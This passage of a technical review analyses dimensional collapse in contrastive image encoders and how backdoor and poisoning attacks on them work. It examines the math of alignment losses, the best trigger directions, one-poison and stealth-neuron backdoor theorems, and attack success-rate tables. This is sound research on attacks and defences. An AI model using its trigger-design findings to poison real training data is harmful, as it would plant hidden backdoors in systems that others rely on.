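| Trainable orthogonal matrix | 52.2% |
| Nothing | 51.5% |
| A new random choice of coordinates at each step | 43.0% |

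An orthogonal matrix, which rotates vectors without weakening any direction, barely helped. Blocking some directions helped, even with a fixed matrix, but only if the same coordinates stayed exempt throughout training. DirectCLR also kept the encoder's output from collapsing. Jing and colleagues report one accuracy per set-up, so the 1.6-point gap between DirectCLR and the trainable matrix could be due to chance. The 11-point gap between DirectCLR and no projector is much less likely to be.

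The coordinates left out of the loss still hold useful information, since a linear probe restricted to the first $d_0$ coordinates scored only 47.9%. The gradient enters the network through those first $d_0$ coordinates, but the last block of layers mixes them, so the gradient reaches every channel of the layer below. A shortcut connection then adds that layer's values to the final output. The last block is therefore working as a nonlinear projector, as Jing and colleagues acknowledge.

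### Before and after the projector

In later experiments, Manna and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and compared the spectra of the encoder's last two layers. Without a projector, the final layer collapsed on all three datasets, while the spectrum of the layer before it was almost the same as with a projector. Adding a projector gave the encoder's final layer more large singular values and moved the very small ones to the end of the projector.

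A plausible reason is that the loss acts directly on only one layer. Training lowers the loss by removing from that layer's output whatever differs between two views of the same photograph, such as brightness. Once the layer's weights on brightness are close to zero, hardly any gradient passes back through them, so training does little to remove brightness from the earlier layers. The information remains one or two layers earlier, where SimCLR's users take their embeddings.

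The 128-dimensional spectrum from 2021 therefore overstates the collapse that a user or an attacker would find in that encoder's output. CLIP is different because it matches images to captions using the same vectors that the loss compared during training.

Removing correlations between coordinates does not prevent collapse either. Manna and colleagues found that the covariance matrix at SimCLR's projector output was close to diagonal, so the coordinates were nearly uncorrelated. But the diagonal entries of such a matrix are roughly its eigenvalues, and some can still be tiny. Manna and colleagues also tested Barlow Twins, a method without negatives whose loss penalises correlated coordinates. Without a projector, it collapsed more than SimCLR did.

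They suspected the last-layer weights, which they had found to be close to zero in encoders trained without a projector. To test this, they added the penalty $\lVert WW^{\top} - I\rVert^2$, which pushes the rows of the weight matrix *W* towards length one and right angles to each other. On ImageNet100, accuracy without a projector rose from 45.8% to 46.8%, but it fell to 44.7% when they regularised the weights of the whole encoder instead. The penalty raised the smallest weights in the CIFAR encoders, so small weights are probably part of the problem. However, the one-point gain is much smaller than the 15 points that a projector added in the 2021 ImageNet runs, although the datasets and tests differ. Either the penalty repaired only some of the collapse, or the projector mostly helps in another way.

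Manna and colleagues tested how well an encoder performs with fewer dimensions by holding part of its 512-dimensional output at zero throughout training. They classified each test image by the labels of its 200 nearest neighbours. With 32 coordinates held at zero, accuracy was 84.7% on CIFAR-10 and 52.5% on CIFAR-100. With 312 held at zero, it was 83.2% and 49.4%. Reducing the usable coordinates from 480 to 200 thus lowered accuracy by 1.5 and 3.1 points, which would make sense if the encoder had been using far fewer than 480 directions.

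The amount of collapse also changes during training. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) tracks effective rank during training, averaged over five random seeds. Runs with a contrastive loss started at a higher rank than unregularised runs without negatives, but their rank settled only with an explicit regulariser. Two encoders trained with the same recipe could therefore differ in effective rank only because one trained for longer.

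### Changing the loss and the learning rate

If ordinary training leaves directions unused, a different loss might fill them. Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, changed SimCLR so that the network returns a small cloud for each image instead of a single point. The cloud has a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$ in each of *d* coordinates. Training draws a random point from it, rescales that point to length one and computes the InfoNCE loss as usual. It also adds the penalty

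$$\frac{1}{2d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(\sigma_k^2 + \mu_k^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_k^2\right)$$

which is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. After rescaling, such a cloud covers the sphere evenly, with no preferred direction. The InfoNCE term stops training from reaching that point, because it needs different images to have different embeddings.

Jeong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 128-dimensional embeddings and compared the singular values of the test-set embedding covariance with those of ordinary SimCLR. Their model's spectra were flatter on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-100 they count nearly twice as many dominant components as for SimCLR. They show this in a plot but don't report effective ranks.

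Some of the flattening may come from noise. The paper defines the covariance in terms of *z*, its symbol for a randomly drawn embedding, whereas its classifiers use the mean μ. If the plotted embeddings are random draws, they include noise that the method adds to every coordinate and that carries no information about the image. For example, a coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image would look fully used in the spectrum but be useless to a classifier.

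The accuracies do not have this problem, but they are mixed. The variational version was more accurate than SimCLR on CIFAR-10 (81.5% against 78.4%), CIFAR-100 (54.6% against 49.6%) and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories (48.5% against 43.1%). It was less accurate on two other image collections, Tiny-ImageNet (37.7% against 39.0%) and STL-10 (60.1% against 60.4%). Jeong and colleagues think the added penalty probably caused these two declines, which they describe as within experimental variance. Their table does not include the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real. The penalty probably spreads embeddings over more directions, but whether this improves accuracy seems to depend on the data.

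A trainer can also change the learning rate. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, free points collapsed into a single dimension at a rate of 1. They also trained real networks, using a widened ResNet-50, batches of 1,024 images and rates from 0.1 to 10. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the standard contrastive losses failed at a rate of 10, while CLOP, which gives each class a fixed orthogonal target, lost much less accuracy.

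Li and colleagues describe the failures as complete collapse, but they judge this from classification accuracy, which would also drop if the weights had diverged. A learning rate of 10 is also extreme. In their experiments on batch size, they set the rate to 0.3 times the batch size divided by 256, which gives 1.2 for a batch of 1,024. The same rule gives 4.8 for a batch of 4,096, matching the rate and batch size that Jing and colleagues used.

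In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues started training a real network at a learning rate of 1.0, the rate that had flattened the simulated points. The supervised contrastive loss still reached 74.8% accuracy with all the labels, and CLOP reached 82.1% with a higher effective rank. Overshooting may well explain why training fails at extreme learning rates, but it is a poor explanation for the few missing directions in an ordinary SimCLR run, whose embeddings were nowhere near a single line.

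### The same recipe with different seeds

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. A number called the seed sets both, so two runs that differ only in their seed can end differently. Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026) found in *Collapse, Not Invariance* that the seed can determine whether a network collapses at all.

They trained AASIST3, a detector that tells genuine speech from synthetic speech, with eight versions of the training objective. Each version was run with seeds 1, 2 and 3, for 24 runs in total. The baseline was cross-entropy, the standard loss for training with labels. Six versions added another loss term, which in one case was SimCLR's contrastive loss. The last added no term and instead used label smoothing, which sets the classifier's target slightly below full certainty.

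Four of the 24 runs collapsed almost completely, not just dimensionally. The average distance between the embeddings of two recordings was 0.01 to 0.17 in those four runs and 1.85 to 13.82 in the other 20. A healthy encoder that produces short vectors could also give small distances, so Lysikova and colleagues checked how well the embeddings separated genuine from synthetic speech relative to their own spread. All four collapsed runs did worse on this measure than every other run.

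One of the four collapsed runs used label smoothing, so collapse did not require an auxiliary loss. Two had a loss term that pulls two altered versions of a recording together by reducing their mean absolute difference, and one had a term that trains the encoder to hide whether a recording had been altered. Each of these three objectives trained normally with at least one other seed. Three of the four collapses occurred at seed 3. No plain cross-entropy or contrastive run collapsed, but the cross-entropy run at seed 3 separated the classes less well than those at the other two seeds. With only three seeds, the researchers could not tell whether the seed or the objective caused the collapses.

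Standard measurements did not reliably distinguish the collapsed runs from the others. The collapsed detectors had average error rates of 48% to 53%, close to guessing, but a run that had not collapsed did worse, at 57.5%. The first principal component held 48% to 79% of the variance in the collapsed runs and 63% to 97% in the others. The share was high in the healthy runs because a detector with only two classes needs little more than one direction. A share of at least 63% limits the participation ratio to about 2.5, so by that measure some of the healthy encoders used fewer dimensions than some of the collapsed ones.

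These results make a single clean run a weak control for an attack experiment. Suppose a recipe collapses in one run out of six, as this one did, and a researcher trains one clean encoder and one poisoned encoder. Even if the poison does nothing, there is a 14% chance (5/6 × 1/6) that only the poisoned encoder collapses. The researcher would need 17 clean runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. Both figures assume independent runs, which is doubtful because three of the four collapses share a seed.

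Using the same seed for both encoders doesn't solve the problem. At seed 3, the cross-entropy encoder trained normally but the label-smoothing encoder collapsed, even though label smoothing isn't an attack. Any small change to training might make a fragile run collapse, including a handful of poisoned files that have no other effect.

Healthy runs also varied widely. The average distance between embeddings in the three contrastive runs was 1.85, 5.93 and 8.73, a nearly fivefold range even though only the seed differed. Lysikova and colleagues treat one of the added loss terms as almost a repeat of cross-entropy because it had so little weight. Training with that term gave a lower average error rate than cross-entropy at seed 1 (30.7% against 34.9%), but the worst result of all 24 runs at seed 2.

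The one-in-six rate can't be assumed to hold for SimCLR or CLIP, because it comes from detectors trained with labels for only four epochs, and the researchers did not tune the weights of the added terms. But the 2021 SimCLR spectrum came with no information about random seeds, so it doesn't show how typical its missing directions were.

### When hard rank and effective rank disagree

Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, give an example of how much a report of collapse can depend on the measure. They trained a small network on labelled handwritten digits, first with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then with a squared-error loss. The second phase produced neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class gather around their own mean. For three seeds, they compared the embeddings at the end of the first phase with those when the network passed their threshold for neural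 collapse, about 150 epochs later.

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rank before neural collapse | 120 | 138 | 105 |
| Hard rank after | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Participation ratio before neural collapse | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Participation ratio after | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The hard rank fell by more than half in every run, while the participation ratio, which Truong and Phan call "effective rank", barely changed and even rose at seed 2. Ten classes at the corners of a simplex span nine dimensions, and the participation ratio was already close to nine before neural collapse set in.

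The measures disagree because of a long tail of very weak directions. Truong and Phan counted every singular value above one ten-thousandth of the largest, so a direction with just over a hundred-millionth of the largest variance still added 1 to the hard rank. For example, embeddings with eight directions of variance 1 and 112 of variance 0.0000001 would have a hard rank of 120 and a participation ratio of 8.0. If the variance of the weak directions fell by a factor of 100, the hard rank would drop to 8 and the participation ratio would stay at 8.0, although the embeddings would barely change.

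Contrastive encoders may behave differently, but the same arithmetic applies to any set of embeddings. The singular values that vanished in the 2021 SimCLR run could have belonged to a tail of very small values like this one, which is easy to see on a logarithmic plot. A drop in hard rank after poisoning would be just as ambiguous unless we also knew the sizes of the eigenvalues before and after.

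## Mathematical analysis of what a backdoor does to embeddings

Chen and colleagues make the clearest claim that attackers use collapse. They argue that the strongest attacks on contrastive encoders succeed because they collapse the embeddings of triggered images. Their equations show that these embeddings gather in one place, but not that the encoder loses dimensions for ordinary images.

In theories about classifiers trained with labels, a trigger works because it is orthogonal to the features of ordinary inputs, whereas Chen and colleagues want to suppress everything orthogonal to the target. These ideas are compatible, despite seeming to conflict, because they concern different vectors.

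### The alignment loss

Chen and colleagues start from attacks in which the attacker controls training. The attacker has reference images $x_r$, which show the target class, and stamps the trigger *t* on unrelated host images $x_s$. Training then minimises the usual contrastive loss plus an alignment loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_s,\,x_r}\big[1 - \cos\big(f(x_s \oplus t),\, f(x_r)\big)\big]$$

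Each stamped image gets a randomly chosen reference image as its partner.

Write *u* for the reference embedding, rescaled to length one, and *v* for the triggered embedding. Any *v* splits into a part along *u* and a part at right angles to it:

$$v = \alpha u + v_\perp, \qquad \alpha = v^{\top}u, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

The number α is the projection of *v* onto *u*. If the target is "truck" and the host image shows a panda, α measures how truck-like the embedding is, and $v_\perp$ contains whatever remains of the panda. The loss has these gradients:

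$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}}{\partial \alpha} = -\frac{\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}{(\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2)^{3/2}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}}{\partial \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2} = \frac{\alpha}{2(\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2)^{3/2}}$$

The first is negative, so gradient descent raises α. The second is positive when α is positive, so descent shrinks $v_\perp$. Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss has two objectives, which they call alignment and compression. They say training drives α towards infinity and $v_\perp$ towards zero, and they call the latter "dimensional collapse".

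### One angle, two descriptions

The gradients are correct, but cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. If *v* has length one, then $\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2 = 1$, so α cannot exceed 1 and it determines the length of $v_\perp$. Increasing the alignment is therefore the same as shrinking $v_\perp$. A projection of 0.60 leaves an orthogonal part of length 0.80, and a projection of 0.98 leaves about 0.20.

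Without rescaling, α can be larger than 1, but the loss still does not push it to grow without limit. Suppose α is 3 and $v_\perp$ has length 4, so the cosine is 0.6. Multiplying both by 100 leaves the cosine at 0.6. The gradients for α and $v_\perp$ cancel exactly for any change that only lengthens *v*, and once $v_\perp$ is zero, the gradient for α is also zero. If *v* were a free point moving in very small steps, it would rotate towards *u* without changing length, and α would stop at 5.

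Before rescaling, an encoder can reach a cosine of 0.98 in two ways. It can raise α from 3 to 19.7 and leave $v_\perp$ alone, or shrink $v_\perp$ from 4 to 0.61 and leave α alone. In the first case, the panda's features are all still there, but the trigger outweighs them. In the second, the encoder has mostly removed them. The alignment loss is the same in both cases, so a low loss is not evidence for Chen and colleagues' claim that the encoder discards the host image's features. A classifier that normalises its inputs, like the one in their evaluation, cannot distinguish the two cases either.

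They also write the average triggered embedding as the sum of a trigger part, a host part and a residual, and argue that training removes the host part and the residual. The residual is whatever makes the two sides equal, so the equation holds for every encoder, clean or backdoored, and doesn't show which part training removes.

### Where triggered embeddings meet

The decomposition uses a single reference embedding, while the loss averages over many. Suppose the reference embeddings $u_r$ have length one and stay fixed, and let *m* be their mean. For a triggered embedding *v* of length one, the average cosine is

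$$\mathbb{E}_r[v^{\top}u_r] = v^{\top}m \leq \lVert m\rVert$$

with equality only when *v* points along *m*. The best position for every triggered embedding is therefore the normalised mean, $m/\lVert m\rVert$, whatever the host image shows.

For example, let two reference embeddings be (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their mean is (0.8, 0), so the best triggered embedding *v* is (1, 0), with an average cosine of 0.8. Copying one of the references would give an average of only 0.64. At (1, 0), the perpendicular part $v_\perp$ is zero relative to the mean direction but has length 0.6 relative to each reference image in the loss. In a real encoder the reference embeddings can also move, and the loss could fall further if the target class contracted. The ordinary contrastive loss counteracts this by pushing different images apart.

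Triggered embeddings that align well with the target must also crowd together. If their average cosine with the target's mean direction is $c$, their average cosine with one another is at least $c^2$. For $c = 0.98$, that is 0.96, and the total variance of the triggered set is at most 0.04. The reverse doesn't follow, since triggered embeddings could crowd together far from the target.

This is triggered-set concentration, and a tight cluster can still have a high effective rank. Suppose each triggered embedding in a 128-dimensional space has a component of 0.98 along the mean direction, and the remaining 0.20 is spread evenly over the other 127 directions. The effective rank of the cluster is then 127. Chen and colleagues support their claim partly by showing that the total variance of triggered embeddings falls during training. They also plot singular values and interpret smaller values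 as reduced rank. But a cluster that shrinks without losing any directions would produce both results.

The alignment loss also does not require the embeddings of ordinary images to change, because every term in it contains a triggered image. An encoder could map all triggered images to one point and still give every ordinary image the same embedding it would have had without the attack.

Measuring ordinary and triggered images together can make the ordinary embeddings appear to have collapsed when they have not. Suppose the ordinary embeddings have length one and spread evenly over 100 directions, which gives a participation ratio of 100. If an equal number of triggered embeddings, all at one point on the same sphere, are included in the same covariance matrix, the ratio drops to 8.3, although no ordinary embedding has moved.

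The normalised-mean result applies only to the cosine loss. Chen and colleagues also describe a version in which the stamped image and the reference image form a positive pair in the contrastive loss. This loss pushes the stamped image away from negatives, which can include other stamped images, so minimising it no longer requires all stamped images to share one point. But at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a batch of 256 would contain only about 1.3 poisoned images, so stamped images would seldom repel each other.

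### What pairing leaves behind

Many earlier poisoning attacks put the trigger on images of the target class so that the encoder learns to associate the two. At test time, the attacker instead adds the trigger to a host image from another class, such as a panda. If no poisoned image combined the trigger with a panda or anything like one, the encoder was never trained to ignore the panda.

Suppose an image of a panda carries a trigger for the class "truck". The trigger adds 0.6 to the embedding's truck coordinate and the panda adds 0.8 to its panda coordinate, so a classifier that picks the larger coordinate outputs "panda". If the encoder had learned to reduce the panda's contribution to 0.1 whenever the trigger is present, the classifier would output "truck". An attacker can therefore make the attack more effective by suppressing the host image's features as well as by strengthening the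 trigger. Pairing many different host images with the same target encourages the encoder to learn this suppression.

Chen and colleagues only hypothesise that a lack of suppression explains why earlier poisons were weaker. Their own poisons did better in most of their ImageNet-100 tests, but also differ from the earlier ones in other ways.

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) supports the idea that pairing alone does not remove image content, and adds that some attacks need that content. According to the paper, the trigger connects the poisoned images to one another, and their visible content connects them to the target class. A trigger that is too faint connects the poisoned images only loosely, while one that is too dominant causes the encoder to learn less of the content, which weakens the link to the target class. An attacker therefore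 can't simply make the trigger stronger when one image has to supply both the trigger and the target.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) suggests that contrastive encoders may learn triggers so readily because of representation invariance, the property that two views of an image get similar embeddings. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes a more specific mechanism, in which a trigger that survives augmentation can become a stable cue for matching views.

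This fits the linear model of ordinary training, in which an encoder keeps features that differ between images but not between views of the same image. If a trigger of strength 1 appears in 0.5% of images and augmentation never alters it, the trigger has a data variance of about 0.005 and no augmentation variance. Its entry in the matrix *X* is therefore positive, so the encoder's response to it grows, slowly at first. The model explains how the encoder learns the trigger, but not why it would forget the panda.

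### Triggers at right angles to the data

Kuniyilh and Machacy point out that contrastive learning has no class labels, so attackers manipulate the geometry of the embeddings instead. Most exact theorems about backdoors, however, cover the case where the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and also changes their labels.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix *C*. The attacker takes some examples from the negative class, adds *s* times a unit trigger direction *t*, and relabels them as positive. A regularised linear classifier with weights θ is then trained on the resulting data. The alignment of θ with μ largely determines accuracy on clean data, and its alignment with *t* determines the response to the trigger.

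They assume that *t* is at right angles to μ, and also to *C*μ, *C*²μ and so on. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and attackers don't usually design a patch to resemble the difference between two classes. For the squared loss, the classifier's weight along the trigger is then approximately

$$\theta^{\top}t \approx \frac{A s}{B + D s^2}$$

where *A*, *B* and *D* are positive and don't depend on *s*. The weight rises with the strength of the training trigger, peaks and then falls.

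Strengthening the training trigger makes a fixed test-time trigger less effective because the poisoned examples become too easy to classify. As a simplification, suppose these examples need an extra 2 units of output to count as positive. The classifier then needs a weight of 2 along the trigger direction *t* if the training trigger has strength 1, but only 0.2 if it has strength 10. A test-time trigger of strength 0.5 therefore contributes 1.0 after training with the weaker trigger and 0.1 after training with the stronger one. Accuracy on clean data improves as the training trigger gets stronger, because the poisoned examples interfere less with the rest.

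The best direction for the trigger is the one in which the data vary least. If *t* is an eigenvector of *C* and the data have variance $\sigma^2$ along it, both *A* and *D* are proportional to $1/(\lambda + \tau\sigma^2)$, where λ is the regularisation strength and τ is a constant that does not depend on the trigger. With λ = 0.1 and τ = 1, this factor is 0.9 for a variance of 1 and 9.1 for a variance of 0.01, so a weak trigger gets ten times the weight in the lower-variance direction.

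Flynn and colleagues saw the same patterns in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poisoned data, averaged over 25 runs. However, their proofs cover only classifiers that are linear in fixed features. The proofs do not include positive pairs or an encoder that learns its own features.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) had already found that the best trigger direction for Gaussian data is the one with the lowest variance. It also found that if clean data have no variance in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed there. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, point out that this result holds only as the training set grows without limit. The 2023 paper also counts an attack as successful if the error on triggered data stays within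 some constant multiple of a clean model's error on clean data, and the constant may be very large.

Peinemann and colleagues prove that one poisoned example can be enough to install a backdoor. If clean data have zero mean and zero variance along the poison's direction, a poisoned linear model gives exactly the same outputs as a clean one on every clean input. Their guarantee for a linear classifier requires the poison's length to grow with the size of the training set, although much shorter poisons worked in their experiments.

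These results suggest a link with ordinary dimensional collapse, because a collapsed encoder leaves directions of its embedding space empty and an attacker might put the trigger there. But the theorems assume that the attacker can add the trigger directly to the classifier's inputs. If those inputs are embeddings, the attacker can use an empty direction only if the triggered image makes the encoder produce a nonzero value there. A linear encoder $z = Wx$ in which the third row of $W$ is zero gives a third coordinate of 0 for every image, with or without a trigger. A nonlinear encoder might produce a nonzero value there for an unusual pattern, and an attacker who poisons its training might create such a response.

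### A neuron that learns the trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, let the model learn one feature. Their setting is again two labelled Gaussian classes, and the attacker adds the trigger to a fraction *q* of one class and flips the labels. The model is a single quadratic neuron:

$$f(x) = w^{\top}x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(a^{\top}x)^2 + c$$

The direction *a* is the neuron's feature, and β sets how strongly the neuron responds to it. The main results concern a hidden trigger, meaning one at right angles to the difference between the classes after the inputs are rescaled to have equal variance in every direction.

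Without the quadratic term, poisoning tilts the linear weights towards the trigger. This shifts a triggered input's output by an amount proportional to $qA^2$, where *A* is the trigger's strength after rescaling. With the quadratic term and a feature that points along the trigger, poisoning also makes β nonzero, and the shift includes a term proportional to $qA^4$. The strength needed for a given success rate therefore scales as $q^{-1/2}$ in the linear model and as $q^{-1/4}$ in the quadratic one. If the attacker poisons 100 times fewer examples, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong in the quadratic one. In both models, accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to $q^2$.

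If *a* is orthogonal to the trigger, β is zero and the feature can't detect the trigger. The neuron therefore needs a feature that overlaps with the trigger, even though a hidden trigger is orthogonal to the class difference. The theorem fixes *a* at its ideal value. When Seddik and Seddik trained *a* by gradient descent along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger was between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum possible.

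They mistakenly write that a trigger needs less strength along a high-variance direction. The required strength is proportional to 1/*T*, where $T = \sqrt{t^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}t}$ and Σ is the covariance within each class. A variance of 4 along the trigger gives *T* = 0.5, and a variance of 0.25 gives *T* = 2, so the trigger in the low-variance direction needs only a quarter of the strength. The formula agrees with Flynn and colleagues, but the claim about high-variance directions contradicts both.

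The experiments support the difference between the two growth rates. However, Seddik and Seddik tested the neuron itself on artificial Gaussian data, sampled using means and covariances estimated from image collections, so that test does not check whether real images behave like Gaussian clouds. They also trained neural networks on image data, and those networks needed weaker triggers when they could learn features than when their features were frozen. All of these models learned from flipped labels, so the exponents of 1/2 and 1/4 can't be assumed to hold for a contrastive encoder.

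### Editing a finished network

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, study an attacker who adds or replaces one neuron in a trained network instead of poisoning its training. The neuron should respond to a trigger input but leave the network's answers unchanged on a validation set the attacker has never seen. Their argument depends on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces that makes a randomly chosen direction almost perpendicular to any fixed vector. In 200 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 0.07. A neuron that responds only to embeddings far along a random direction will therefore probably not activate on any validation input.

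Suppose the validation set has *M* inputs, the embeddings have *d* dimensions, and the trigger's embedding lands exactly where the attacker intended. The probability of success is then at least

$$1 - M\,\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma\big((d+1)/2\big)}\cdot\frac{(1-\varphi^2)^{(d-1)/2}}{\varphi}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The number φ is the projection onto the trigger's direction that the proof requires every validation embedding to stay below, as a fraction of the largest allowed embedding length. With *M* = 2,500 and φ = 0.3, the guarantee is 98% for *d* = 200. For *d* = 20 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing, although a larger φ could compensate.

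The guarantee also depends on how accurately the attacker can place the trigger's embedding. In one example with 200 dimensions, it is 0.956 for a relative error of 1% and 0.105 for an error of 5%. A second theorem raises these figures to 0.999 and 0.990 by assuming that validation embeddings are random and that no small region holds too many of them. Tyukin and colleagues use the term "concentrational collapse" for this effect, in which a seemingly large validation set offers little more protection than a small one. The effect is unrelated to embeddings losing dimensions.

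The second theorem excludes exact dimensional collapse because it requires the probability of landing in a ball of radius *r* to be at most a constant times $r^d$. If embeddings occupy only *k* of the *d* dimensions, that probability can shrink no faster than $r^k$ around some points, which is too slow for any constant to work. Both theorems also require that the attacker can find an input whose embedding lies close to the chosen point. If collapse limited inputs to 20 of 200 directions, the relevant dimension would be 20, and the 98% guarantee above would no longer hold.

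The proofs don't involve contrastive training, and the experiments used standard image classifiers. The theorems could apply to a network built on a contrastive encoder, but they describe what an attacker can add to a finished model, not how training affects triggered images.

### The two meanings of "orthogonal"

In the theories about labelled data, orthogonality describes the trigger in the model's input. The model can easily detect a patch orthogonal to the class features without changing how it treats clean inputs. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, $v_\perp$ describes part of the encoder's output, and an attacker wants this part to be small compared with the part along *u*.

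One encoder can do both. Suppose an image has three input features, truck, panda and patch, each either 0 or 1, and the encoder computes

$$f = \big(\text{truck} + \text{patch},\;\; \text{panda}\times(1-\text{patch})\big)$$

A clean panda has the embedding (0, 1). Adding the patch changes the embedding to (1, 0), the same as that of a clean truck. The patch is a separate input feature, orthogonal to the panda and truck features, but the patched panda's embedding has no component orthogonal to the truck direction.

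Without the multiplication, this encoder could not remove the panda coordinate. A linear encoder can only add the patch's contribution, so a panda with the patch would have the embedding (*k*, 1), where *k* is the weight on the patch. Increasing *k* from 1 to 5 raises the embedding's cosine with the truck direction from 0.71 to 0.98 but leaves the panda coordinate at 1.

Whether a trigger can stay orthogonal in the embedding as well depends on what the attacker can poison. If the attacker can flip labels in the data used to train the final classifier, the classifier can learn to respond to a direction in which ordinary embeddings have no component. If the attacker can poison only the encoder, the user trains the classifier on clean embeddings, and a regularised linear classifier gives no weight to a coordinate that is always 0. It would give the same output for a clean panda at (0, 1, 0)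 and a triggered one at (0, 1, 5), so this attacker has to move the embedding towards *u*.

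## Experiments in which the attacker poisons the training data

An attacker who can poison only the encoder has to move triggered embeddings towards the target class, but the embeddings don't necessarily have to crowd together there. To test whether crowding itself raises the ASR, an experimenter would vary how concentrated the triggered embeddings are and keep the rest of the attack the same. None of the experiments below quite does that. Most compare attacks that differ in several ways at once, so it is clearer which attacks work better than why they do.

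### Noisy Alignment

Chen and colleagues designed Noisy Alignment to get the effect of the alignment loss from poisoned images alone. It makes training more likely to treat a view of an unrelated host image with the trigger and a view of the target class as a positive pair. Contrastive training then pulls their embeddings together. The researchers compare it with a simple patch attack, which stamps the trigger on images of the target class, and with CorruptEncoder, which makes the trigger and a target object more likely to appear in different views of one image but isn't designed to suppress host features.

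The researchers trained ResNet-18 encoders with four methods that they call contrastive, although only SimCLR and MoCo v2 use negatives. BYOL and SimSiam match two views of each image and avoid complete collapse by other means. After 300 epochs, they tested each encoder with a linear probe. They poisoned about 650 images in ImageNet-100, or 0.5%. For CIFAR-10, they report the same percentage but about 2,500 poisoned images, which would be 5% of the 50,000 training images.

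They also tested two attacks that need more access. In one, the attacker chooses positive pairs during training. In the other, BadEncoder, the attacker adds an alignment term to the loss. The ASRs on ImageNet-100 were:

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch attack | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CorruptEncoder | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
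| Attacker chooses training pairs | 97.3% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| BadEncoder | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Noisy Alignment beat the better of the two earlier attacks by 30 points with MoCo v2 and 46 points with SimSiam. With BYOL the gain was only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance, since the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs.

The CIFAR-10 results fit the theory less well. Chen and colleagues treat control over training as an upper limit on what poisoning can achieve, but Noisy Alignment had a higher ASR than the pair-choosing attack with three of the four methods, including 85.6% against 79.5% with SimCLR. Poor training in the pair-choosing run may explain the MoCo v2 result, since that run's accuracy on clean images was only 66.5%, compared with 82.8% for Noisy Alignment. It doesn't explain the results with SimSiam and SimCLR, where the two attacks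 had similar clean accuracies.

Chen and colleagues also report a "backdoored accuracy", which appears to be the classifier's accuracy at naming the true class of triggered images. It roughly indicates how much of the host image survives. With MoCo v2, it was 30.1% for the patch attack and 12.2% for Noisy Alignment, and Noisy Alignment's ASR was 34 points higher. With BYOL, it also fell by more than half, from 24.1% to 10.8%, but the ASR hardly changed. The classifier assigned most of the images it no longer recognised to wrong classes other than the target, and the share of images in those classes rose from about 6% to about 18%. At least by this measure, hiding the host image is therefore not enough to raise the ASR.

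### What the geometric plots measure

Their evidence that successful attacks concentrate triggered embeddings comes from two plots computed on triggered images. The plot of singular values can't distinguish a loss of rank from a cluster that shrinks equally in every direction.

The other plot shows how the triggered embeddings change during training under Noisy Alignment, the pair-choosing attack and the patch attack. In Chen and colleagues' conference version, the horizontal axis is the projection onto the centre of the reference embeddings, and the vertical axis is the projection onto a random direction perpendicular to it. The colour shows the total variance (the trace of the covariance matrix).

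The vertical axis provides very little information. A ResNet-18 embedding has 512 dimensions, which leaves 511 orthogonal to the reference direction. If a unit-length embedding has a projection of 0.6 onto the reference direction, its orthogonal part has length 0.8, but its component along a random one of those 511 directions is typically only about 0.035. The plotted values, between −0.05 and 0.02, would look much the same whether or not the orthogonal part had collapsed.

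The total variance does measure concentration, but it partly duplicates the horizontal axis, because triggered embeddings that align well with the target must also be close together. A well-aligned attack will therefore be dark in this plot, so the colour can't show whether concentration helped the attack beyond the effect of alignment.

Neither plot includes ordinary images, so the plots can't show whether the poisoned encoders' embeddings of those images lost dimensions. There is also no clean encoder to compare the trajectories with.

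### Unrelated images and restricted crops

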